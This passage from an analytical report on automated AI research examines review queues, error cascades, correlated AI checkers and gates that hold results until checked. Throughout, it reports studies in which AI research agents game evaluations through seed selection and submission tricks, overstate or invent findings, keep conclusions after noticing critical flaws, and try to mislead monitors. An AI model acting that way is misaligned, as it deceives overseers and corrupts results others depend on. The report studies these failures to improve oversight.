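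Rasheed and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that an agent that searches the literature, runs tools and writes up its findings can produce a report in minutes, but a careful reader then has to trace which passage supports which sentence. One of their examples comes from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early automated research system that tried to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Accuracy went up, but so did resource use, and the paper still presented the outcome as improved efficiency. In another case, the plan called for testing several settings, a later version of the code effectively tested one, and the paper described the full range. A reviewer would have to compare the plan, the code and the text to find either problem.

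A reviewer with the authority to act can decide quickly. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds the bug at 9:30 a.m. may have to ask a manager before deleting a model that took a week to train, and the people whose project relies on that model may object. Meanwhile, the agents keep working. If the manager agrees at 3:30 p.m., three more generations have passed, and at $r = 0.3$ the family has more than doubled since the reviewer found the bug. Blocking new uses during the discussion would avoid most of that growth.

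Carrying the decision through can take minutes or weeks, depending mainly on whether anyone recorded where the result went.

### The review queue

A queue can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose that $\lambda$ results arrive per working day on average and that one reviewer can judge $\mu$ per day. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time a result spends in the system, from joining the queue to the end of the check, is

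$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

$W$ covers both $t_{\text{queue}}$ and $t_{\text{judge}}$. The formula holds under fairly strict assumptions. Results arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. A single reviewer checks every result in the order it arrives. The average arrival rate is below the reviewer's capacity, and the queue has run long enough to reach a steady state.

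A reviewer who works eight hours a day and needs half an hour per result on average can review 16 results a day ($\mu = 16$). If 12 results arrive each day, the mean time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is a quarter of a working day, or two hours. If 15 arrive, an increase of 25%, the mean time quadruples to a full working day. At 16 or more arrivals a day, the backlog has no stable limit.

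When 15 results arrive a day and the reviewer can handle 16, each result still takes a whole day to get through review, because results come in bunches and a reviewer who had nothing to do on Monday morning can't use those hours on Tuesday. At 12 arrivals a day, the reviewer has enough slack to work through each bunch before the next one comes, but at 15 there is very little.

The nine agents run 108 experiments a day. If each one produces a result that needs a check, the backlog grows by 92 results on the first day and reaches 460 after five days, which is nearly 29 working days of reviewing for one reviewer. Seven reviewers could just about keep up. With one reviewer, the queue stays stable only if no more than 15 results a day are sent for review, about one in seven, so a person or a system has to choose which ones. Some software developers already use AI for part of this choice. *Level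 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, reports that 25% of developers used it to decide which changes deserved their attention.

The formula also measures time in working hours, but agents run at night and on weekends too. At 15 arrivals a day, a result that joins the queue at noon on Friday and takes the average time will leave it at noon on Monday, which is 72 hours, or 36 generations, later.

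Nights cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 12 results a day arrive evenly around the clock and the reviewer works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Eight results are then waiting each morning. If each review takes exactly half an hour, the reviewer finishes the first at 9:30 a.m. and the eighth at 1 p.m. A result that appeared just after 5 p.m. is first in line, but it still waits more than sixteen hours to be judged. At $r = 0.3$, it has seven or eight dependents by then.

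### Points of no return

Whether 22 dependents are a nuisance or a disaster depends on what they are. A wrong result can have several kinds of consequence, and each has its own point after which a correction comes too late. Roughly in order of severity, these points are:

1. agents have spent computing time on it;
2. a laboratory has abandoned a research direction because of it;
3. somebody has trained a model on it;
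4. the result, or something built on it, has been released or published;
5. it has entered the data that developers use to train later models.

Nobody can recover spent computing time, but it is often cheap. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent-hour, so 22 wasted two-hour experiments would cost just under $1,000. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some top AI researchers run up computing costs of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

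An abandoned direction is usually worse because nobody notices the loss. The laboratory can in principle reopen the direction at any time, but by then the agents have spent weeks improving the alternative, and the abandoned method looks bad by comparison. The loss becomes permanent when the project ends or the money runs out.

A single model trained on a false result is easy to delete, but the problem is much harder to deal with once that model has shaped others. In one extreme case in the April 2026 study, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. It used the version with the best test score to train the next generation of models, then repeated the process. Each chosen version's score was partly luck. A reviewer who caught this after one round would have had one model to discard, but after several rounds every model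 in the line would have descended from a lucky pick.

Release takes the result outside the laboratory's control, as the email to the partner company did.

Entry into training data comes last because an error there can influence systems with no visible link to the original experiment. Wen and colleagues suggest training future research agents on the full logs of automated research, including dead ends. An undetected false negative in those logs could teach those agents to avoid a method that works. Rasheed and colleagues worry more generally that large volumes of agent output will flow back into training and evaluation and make both less reliable. A developer who discovers the error after training may have to retrain the model without the bad data.

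The test is the same at each point. If $T_i$ is the time from the appearance of a result to point $i$, a human can still prevent that consequence when

$$L < T_i.$$

A decision to stop a result before it reaches a particular point needs to reach only the dependents that lead there. In the overnight case, somebody had until 8 a.m. to reach the job that emailed the partner company, but could have dealt with the trained model later.

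By the time the researcher found the bug, the faulty result had passed the first four points on the list. The fifth was probably still weeks or months away.

The worst consequences often take the longest to arrive, so slow review can still be worthwhile. A reviewer who needs three weeks won't save any computing time but may well keep a false result out of the next training set. It is hard to say how long that will remain true. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, calls AI systems that help build their successors a major factor in the company's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). If developers train new models more often, reviewers will have less time to catch a false result before it enters a training set.

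The test applies to each result separately, so an average latency below $T_i$ isn't enough to pass it. Under the queue's assumptions, the chance that a result spends longer than $t$ in the system is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$. With 12 arrivals a day, the mean time in the system is two working hours. If the point of no return comes after four, the review will finish too late for about 14% of results, even before counting the time to notice, decide and carry out the decision.

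### What happened when programmers' output doubled

The queue formula treats a reviewer's capacity as fixed. The best evidence on what real reviewers do under pressure comes from software companies, where AI has already given people more work to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into the main version of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The added changes were larger than before and included more new features and bug fixes, so developers didn't reach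 the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of changes that were later reverted did not rise. Taken alone, this looks like a good sign that review can keep pace with AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

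He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster. It sent people a smaller share of the changes, though still more than twice as many as before, and they seem to have spent less effort on many of them. A reviewer can always raise $\mu$ by looking less carefully, which keeps the measured latency low. A laboratory could then meet the condition $L < T$ without anyone making a real judgement.

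Some changes are fine, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer wasn't paying attention. But it would be surprising if the number of changes that deserved a comment had stayed at three per reviewer while everything else doubled.

The flat revert rate is weak evidence about quality, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't count unnoticed defects, failures in service that people fix without reverting the code, or code that works but is hard to maintain. Their data are better at ruling out a sudden collapse in quality than a slow decline. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on its use, and He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry.

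Despite the shortcuts, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found, in data from 718 firms, that review times rose after firms adopted AI agents. Reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision at their company. The 718-firm study is a better guide to what usually happens, while the single-company study shows in more detail how people coped.

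Google's figures cover human involvement more broadly. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that humans remain involved, even though AI is automating some parts. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

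The 88% measures steering rather than review. Somebody who steers an agent towards a solution has not necessarily checked the result, and a human may still review an unsteered change before it is merged. Steering does make a change easier to notice, because at least one person knows it exists. But the remaining 12% can be a lot of work to review. If 12% of the nine agents' 108 daily experiments ran without any human involvement, that would be 13 a day, enough to take up most of one reviewer's time.

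### From code to research findings

The way people respond to overload seems most likely to carry over from code to research. Reviewers' hours are limited in a laboratory too, and managers who want results will be tempted to send more of the work to automated checks. Jeannot expects the volume of machine-generated output to overwhelm peer review for much the same reason. This argument relies on an analogy with programmers, though, and the company in He and colleagues' study had no research findings to review.

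The time each check takes probably carries over less well to research. The median change at that company in April 2026 was 61 lines, and reviewers could usually see all of it on one screen. A research finding also depends on the data, the comparison the agent chose, and how many times it tried before it got the number it reported, so half an hour per result may be optimistic. But some findings are quicker to check than code. If an agent claims that a method raises a score, the reviewer can sometimes run the method on fresh test data and check the score.

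Agents may also need closer checking when they do research than when they write routine code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The result is early and based on a single technique, but if agents often overstate their findings, a reviewer can't save time by trusting their summaries. According to Udinmwen, agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, so a person may see some of this work only when it is done.

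A pull request usually waits for approval before it becomes part of the program, so an overloaded reviewer mostly delays the person who wrote it. On a forum like the one in the April 2026 study, agents can use a finding as soon as it appears, so an overloaded reviewer causes a dependency cascade instead of a delay. Programmers will complain when reviews are slow, which gives managers a reason to hire another reviewer, but research agents that build on unreviewed results give them no such reason.

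The flat revert rate applies least well to automated research. Faulty code often crashes or annoys a customer, and somebody then looks for the cause. A data filter that does nothing can sit in a training script for months without producing an error message. People will learn that the finding behind it was false only if a reviewer happens to check it, or if a later experiment goes wrong because of it and someone works out why.

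## Whether later experiments catch errors or carry them forward

The cascade model counts every dependent as damage, but most dependents are experiments, and an experiment that uses a false result might expose it. If false results usually failed when somebody used them, fast reuse would be a form of quality control, and experiments on a busy forum would expose errors before a reviewer read them.

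Agents do sometimes test a premise before they rely on it. When Wen and colleagues made their agents follow a fixed workflow, the agents rushed into full experiments even if an idea depended on an untested assumption. Without prescribed steps, they first ran a quick experiment that used little compute to test the assumption, and started full training only once it held. This evidence comes from development logs, and the agents were testing assumptions behind their own ideas. Still, an agent that tested other agents' posts the same way would catch some false ones with a few minutes of computing.

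Suppose each dependent has a 10% chance of exposing the false result it uses, independently of the others. If a false result has 22 dependents, as in the earlier example with a 24-hour delay, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%.

That calculation assumes every false result has the same chance of exposure, though. Suppose instead that half of all false results have a 20% chance of exposure each time an agent uses them, and the other half have none. The average is still 10%, but after 22 dependents the chance that a false result has been exposed is only about 50%, and further reuse cannot raise it above 50%. How well reuse catches errors therefore depends heavily on the share of false results that it can never expose.

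### When a false result breaks later work

Later work exposes a false result when the error makes that work visibly fail. Suppose an agent posts a function that is meant to sort a dataset by date but doesn't. If the next agent's program needs the dates in order, it will probably crash or print nonsense.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) reports a case in which an agent had to train a model to solve a type of equation by learning from examples. The instructions mentioned the exact solution to one test equation, so the agent submitted that formula and never opened the training data. The formula's error was close to zero. But anyone who tried it on a different equation would immediately get the wrong answer, because it solves only the one in the test.

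The faulty data filter from the overnight case is harder to catch. Its author's script scored the old model twice, so the accuracy appeared unchanged. An agent that copies both the filter and the scoring script will repeat the mistake and get the same result, but one that writes its own scoring script may notice a drop in accuracy.

Comparisons can hide an error even when the script works. If an agent uses the filter to train two models and compares them, the filter may harm both about equally. The agent can then correctly identify the better model without discovering the problem with the filter. A larger gain from something else the agent changed at the same time can also hide a small loss from the filter.

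When an experiment breaks, someone has to identify the cause correctly. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have AI agents write a machine-learning paper from start to finish, three of which failed. In one failure, the coding agent made an error while building a standard system for comparison. Instead of looking for the cause, it replaced one part of the experiment after another with something simpler. In another, training was so slow that the agent hit time limits after only 1% of the steps. It treated the delay as a bug and swapped the planned method for a more familiar one, which removed the idea the experiment was supposed to test.

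An agent that behaves like this can run into a false premise and never report it. It gets some version of the experiment working and posts the outcome, and the premise stays in the log with one more apparent success supporting it. Trehan and Chopra also saw agents declare success despite obvious failures, and people ended most of the failed experiments. This evidence comes from only four attempts, with coding models that are now several generations old, so the behavior may be less common today.

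### The lucky seeds of April 2026

The cheating in the April 2026 study shows how each experiment in a chain can confirm a bad result. In the extreme case described earlier, an agent repeatedly used the best-scoring of many random seeds to train the next generation of models.

The first step scores well because the best of many tries is better than a typical try. Suppose a method has a true average score of 0.60, and scores from different seeds vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. These numbers are made up. The best of 20 seeds will then score, on average, about

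$$0.60 + 1.87 \times 0.03 \approx 0.66,$$

where 1.87 is the expected height of the best of 20 draws, in standard deviations. The method is exactly as good as it was before.

Some of this gain may be real. A few seeds produce slightly better models, while others produce models that happen to do well on these test questions. If these two effects contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the 0.056 gain would remain on new questions.

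The next generation learns from the winner, so it inherits any real advantage the winner had. It also picks up the winner's answering patterns, so it will tend to get some of the same test questions right by luck. Then the agent tries another batch of seeds and chooses the best again. Each choice among 20 models can pass up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the test answers to later models. This isn't much, but there was no limit on how often the agents could submit.

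The models did get those questions right, and nobody faked a score. But the test set had become part of the training process, so it no longer measured how well the models would do on anything else. Each generation was in effect a new experiment that assumed the previous winner was good, and its results were consistent with that assumption because the same questions decided both.

A second agent that reran the whole procedure, including the selection, would probably also get a high score and could honestly report a replication. To find the problem, it would have to train the method once with a seed it had not selected, or score the winner on questions that had not been used to choose it.

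Wen and colleagues tried to make this kind of cheating harder. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and kept using the same tricks. In one trick, an agent picked the five test examples it was least sure about, submitted both possible answers for each, and kept whichever raised the score. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

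### Why the shortcuts passed a second test

A common defence against false results of this kind is an out-of-distribution test, which uses questions that differ in kind from the training questions. A method that has only memorized quirks of the training questions should do badly on such a test. Wen and colleagues used these tests for mathematics and coding, but the shortcuts passed them.

In both subjects, a model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. The agents found that in mathematics the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. A program can count answers without understanding mathematics or using the weak teacher that the study was about. The training questions came from a large general collection and the out-of-distribution questions came from a competition, but counting works on both sets if solvers agree on right answers more often than on any single wrong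 one.

The coding shortcut came from the researchers' precaution of collecting solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would give the answer away. The agents worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct ones. The shortcut carried over to the harder problems in the second test, probably because a model that writes better programs for easy problems usually writes better ones for hard problems too.

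The tests used different problems, but the researchers had assembled the solutions in the same way, and the shortcuts exploited how the solutions were assembled. A later agent would see high scores on both the main test and the test designed to catch overfitting, so it would have good reason to build on the method. It would discover the flaw only if it applied the method where each problem has a single solution, which leaves nothing to count or group. This is also why Wen and colleagues recommend checking agents' discoveries on several entirely new datasets.

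### How often unreviewed results are faulty

The most detailed figures on faults in agents' research come from Fei and colleagues. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task described what was known and what remained puzzling, but withheld the paper's findings. Eight agents, each a language model paired with the software that runs it, worked through every task alone, from the first idea to a final report and a review of their own work. This produced 800 complete records of about 92 steps each.

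Experts read a sample of the records and sorted the faults they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then looked for those patterns in all 800 records. It found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. The table lists some of the most common patterns.

| Fault | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a critical flaw in its own work and left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
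| The report claimed too much and buried negative results | 78.1% |
| The method did not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code did something different from what the report described | 72.1% |
| The validation was circular or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| The agent replaced the required measure with one it could satisfy | 68.1% |
| The report made claims that no run supported | 60.5% |

Crashes, numerical errors and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the instances. These faults are the most likely to stop a later experiment, so their small share is evidence against the idea that errors surface when results are used. A small share is to be expected, because an agent can't finish a report while its program keeps crashing, so it fixes the crash first. By the time a result reaches a forum, its author has already removed many of the errors that would make a later program fail,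 while errors that don't cause failures remain.

One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. It reported in its abstract that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that the comparison was uninterpretable. It could easily have retrained the network. Another agent that retrieved only the abstract would have seen a clear result to build on and missed the flaw, which a person reading the review would have found in a minute.

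The judge looked for faults in the process, and a flawed process can still reach a true conclusion, so the rates don't mean that four in five conclusions are false. In 43.8% of runs, the judge found that the agent had been right for the wrong reason. The judge also makes mistakes. On 50 records that experts had labelled, the experts had also marked about 85% of the faults it reported, and it found about 81% of the faults they had marked. Fei and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each pattern, and they have less confidence in the group of patterns that includes the one at the top of the table. All runs had fixed limits on time and computing, which may have led some agents to stop early.

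Better models had only modestly fewer faults, with about 14 per run for the best of the eight systems and 18 for the worst. The difference was much larger for invented results, which turned up in 3 of 100 runs for two Claude models and 36 of 100 for the weakest system on this measure. Stronger models seem to make up fewer numbers but remain nearly as likely to draw conclusions their experiments don't support. Rerunning an experiment can easily disprove an invented number, but it will reproduce a real number that the report misinterprets.

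### Faults that the final paper hides

In a smaller study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for particular faults under controlled conditions. They invented a task about patterns of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that used the test data properly should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory peeked at the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs and 97% in another. In these runs it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, which the final papers sometimes left out. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its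 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

Another experiment tested for the same kind of selection as in the seed case. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate studies and had its internal scoring function pick the best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked this candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A paper that reports the chosen candidate's test score will therefore tend to overstate how good the method is, even without any intent to cheat.

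Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of fault, first in the final paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. Half of the examples contained the fault in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The improvement was largest for leaks of test data into training, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

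The laboratories on the preprint server described earlier read each other's papers, which in this test contained almost no usable evidence of the faults. Agents that exchange code are better placed to find them, provided they read the code as well as run it.

Even with everything available, the model missed 22% of the faulty cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of every 100 results had a given fault, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Newer models would probably do better. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

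### Planting errors and watching them spread

Researchers have deliberately planted errors in groups of agents to see what happens next. Their experiments use short tasks, mostly of a few steps, and none follows a research programme over days or weeks.

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a team of agents twice on the same question, once with clean information and once with damaged information. The questions came with files such as spreadsheets, documents and images, and the damage imitated software misreading a file. The study covered 614 pairs of runs on 32 tasks, with three language models.

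In 40.3% of the pairs, the damage changed the steps the agents took, but they still reached the same answer as in the clean run. When stray symbols appeared in the number cells of one spreadsheet, for example, the agents took nine steps instead of three, rechecked their calculations and recovered. In 39.9%, both the steps and the answer changed. In 15.3%, the agents took almost the same steps but got a different answer, and in the remaining 4.5% the damage made no difference.

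The agents reached the right outcome in nearly half of the runs, which supports the optimistic view. But more than a quarter of the runs that went wrong did so silently. In one of these, a watermark on an image led the agents to leave entries out of a list, although the sequence of agents and tools did not change.

Many automatic safeguards respond to failed tools, repeated attempts and rising costs, so silent failures don't trigger them. The median silent failure used as much text as a clean run, while runs that recovered typically used 1.5 times as much. A laboratory that stops runs for using too much text would therefore interrupt some agents while they are correcting an error and let the silent failures continue.

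Contamination can also build up along a chain. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, passed work through four agents acting as planner, executor, specialist and validator. Over 100 runs without added protection, the share showing the planted content rose from 40% to 75% along the chain, so having a validator as the last agent evidently wasn't enough to prevent contamination.

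Whether a planted item persisted depended on the kind of item and on the model. One small model rejected the claim that the capital of France is Lyon every time, through ten further turns of conversation, but kept following planted preferences and instructions in every trial. Wang attributes this to the model having already learned the capital of France, while it had learned nothing comparable that conflicted with a preference. Two other models accepted false facts and retained them.

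A new research finding is more like the planted preference than the capital of France, because no model learned the right answer in training. An agent that reads the finding on a forum has little to compare it with. The agent can catch a claim that contradicts established knowledge, but established knowledge doesn't settle the claims most worth posting.

### More connections, more exposure

In a chain, an error reaches one new agent at a time, while in a forum it reaches every agent at once. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, studied this with six copies of Grok 4.3 connected in three different networks, where each agent could hear from two, four or all five of the others. They planted one false claim and ran 36 short fictional tasks in each network, for a total of 108 trials.

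In every network, about a third of the agents that heard the false claim adopted it. The experiment's design fixed this rate in advance. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own private source, and the false report always had a score of 0.80. Two of the six private sources scored lower than that, and the model followed the scores in all 420 of its decisions, so a third of the exposed agents switched. Niu and colleagues call this a controlled test of instruction-following and make no claim about how often errors spread on their own.

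The average number of agents that adopted the claim directly from the first agent rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. More agents heard the claim in the denser networks, though they were no more likely to believe it when they did. In the April study, copying all findings into every sandbox increased exposure in the same way.

Fewer connections have a cost, however, because agents also use them to compare answers. Niu and colleagues put the two effects into one model. Let $q$ be the chance that an exposed agent adopts a false claim and passes it on, $\tau$ the average exposure along each connection, and $k$ the number of neighbours. The claim tends to spread when

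$$R = q\tau k$$

is greater than 1. In their illustration, agents whose separate reports are right 65% of the time need at least 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With $q = 1/3$ and $\tau = 0.12$, an error starts to multiply at 25 neighbours, so there is room between the two limits. If $q$ is twice as high, errors already multiply at 13 neighbours and no network meets both requirements.

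The lower limit of 16 neighbours depends on the agents making their mistakes independently. If they tend to be wrong about the same things, either they need more neighbours or no number will be enough.

### AI checkers and the mistakes they share with AI authors

Jeannot makes this a general objection to automated science, arguing that science corrects itself because the people who check a result have different training, equipment and incentives from those who produced it. Jeannot calls replication by agents built on the same model "an echo", because a blind spot present when they propose an experiment remains when they run and validate it.

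Studies of AI judges support the first half of the argument, that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was greater for accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out how much evidence is lost as a result. Their judges had to pick the better of two chatbot replies, with trusted answers to compare against. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

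$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The main group consisted of five small open-weight models (models anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. If ten agents endorse a result on a forum, a reader should probably discount the count in a similar way.

The evidence gives less support to the second half of the argument, that a shared model causes the problem. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Among all the leading models Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's judges did with each other. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation. A laboratory that has one company's model check another's may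 therefore gain less independence than it expects. Sharing a model does seem to matter somewhat, since two judges trained from the same small model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Even a different kind of system may not catch the errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised judging models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Shared training is one possible explanation. Another is that the human raters disagreed among themselves, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

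A short calculation shows what these correlations could do to checking. Suppose an author and a checker each get a yes-or-no question wrong with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. When the author is wrong, the checker is wrong too with probability

$$p + \rho(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, roughly the values for the three leading models, a checker that is right 92% of the time would miss about 60% of the author's mistakes, because it tends to fail on the same questions. If its errors were independent of the author's, it would miss only 8%.

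The small open-weight judges shared far fewer errors with the leading models, with a correlation of about 0.07, but they were wrong about a third of the time. The same reasoning, adjusted for their higher error rate, suggests that such a checker would miss about 45% of the strong author's mistakes and object to a third of its correct answers. It would catch more mistakes, but its false objections would waste a lot of attention. Mixing the two groups raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset, but the three leading models alone still had the more accurate majority vote there, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

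All of these figures come from judging short texts, where the checker sees the same words as the author and has to form an opinion. When checking research, it can also run the code, count the rows in a dataset or compare a number in the abstract with the number in the log. A shared blind spot matters less when the answer is recorded in a file.

There is also direct evidence that a model can catch its own mistakes in a new conversation. When Wang asked eight models to check an answer in a new conversation, without the planted material in view, contamination fell by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Checking within the same conversation was much less reliable and made one model worse. An external check cut contamination by 50% to 100%, but Wang treats this as an upper limit because the method relies on trusted reference answers, which a laboratory working on a new question doesn't have. Each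 model faced only 20 trials per condition. Still, the drop in contamination when the same model checked in a new conversation suggests that the mistakes didn't come entirely from what the models share.

The pattern at the top of Fei and colleagues' table supports the same conclusion. In 82.5% of runs, the model that made a critical mistake also found it and wrote it down, but published the conclusion anyway, and nothing in the system prevented this. Jeannot's argument can't explain those cases, because the model was checking its own work and had seen the flaw. Some flaws surely escaped both the model and the AI judge, and a shared blind spot may well be why, but a study that relies on an AI judge can't reliably count them.

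## Holding results back until they are checked

A laboratory can refuse to publish a report when its author has already recorded a critical flaw in it. This requires only a gate, which keeps a result from reaching the next step until somebody has made a decision about it. Faster review shortens the intervention latency $L$, whereas a gate leaves $L$ unchanged and lengthens $T$, the time to the point of no return. For the gated step, $L < T$ holds however slow the reviewer is, but the laboratory has to wait for the decision.

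There are four natural places for a gate.

| Gate | What it checks | Who checks | What waits | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an experiment runs | The plan and the code | Usually a program or a language model | Every experiment, briefly | Errors that appear only in the results |
| Before anyone reuses a result | The finding and its evidence | A human, perhaps after an automated screen | Work that would build on the result | Errors the reviewer misses |
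| Before a chain of unreviewed results passes a set depth | The chain, from the bottom up | A human | The longest lines of work | A false result with many direct dependents |
| Before an irreversible step | Everything the step relies on | A human with the authority to refuse | Only that step | Wasted computing and abandoned directions |

### Before an experiment runs

Checking a plan takes little effort because there is nothing to undo yet. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested a gate before the run together with one after it. Before any code runs, the agent submits a contract that names the run, the measures it will report and the files it will produce. Three other agents must approve the contract, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, a program queries a separate tracking system to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that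 the files are there.

Chen gave eight small machine-learning tasks to three versions of the system. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight, but the check found no evidence for any of these claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. The gates increased the total time by about 8%, from 24 minutes to 26.

The comparison is less dramatic than it looks. Logging to the tracking system was optional in the version without gates, so some of the eight failures may be work that the agent finished but never logged. In a version with only the later gate, two tasks failed the check. Chen counts both as hallucinations, but the gate did stop them, so the earlier gate mainly saved two pointless runs. It may also have blocked a good one, because the eighth task passed in the version with only the later gate, according to the task-by-task results. (Elsewhere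 the study gives a different total for that version, five verified tasks instead of six.)

EviBound also checks only that evidence exists, not that the finding is right. The result from the faulty filter in the overnight case would probably have passed both gates, since the run finished, the files were there and the accuracy was plausible.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, put a more demanding check before each run. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before running a method, an agent had to describe it in a short paper without results. One monitor, also a language model, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or took training data from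 a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again. The evaluator did not score unapproved methods.

Comparing the code with the paper is meant to catch one of the most common faults in agents' research, which is code that does something different from what the report describes. The agent also can't change the paper afterwards, so it can't adjust the stated aim to fit the result.

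After each run, a separate monitor searched the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent ran the same model again, hoping noise would raise its score. In ten, the agent wrote training data that copied a test's format while trying to avoid detection, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. A few cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run. A gate that reads code is unlikely to stop a lucky re-run, because the code is unchanged and breaks no rule.

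Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved them and reviewed the suspected cheating, so a trick it doesn't recognise as cheating could have passed every stage. The model's attempts to cheat still tended to appear in its written reasoning, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

The study had another gate after each run, which shows how much a statistical check can let through. It disqualified a method if the trained model got significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. "Significantly" meant that the new score's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the old one's. With $n$ questions and a score of $p$, the interval extends on each side by about

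$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 questions and a score of 70%, each interval extends 6.4 percentage points on either side of the score, so the two intervals separate only after a drop of nearly 13 points. The best methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the gate passed every one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. To detect a drop half as large, they would have needed about four times as many questions for every method.

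### Before a result is reused

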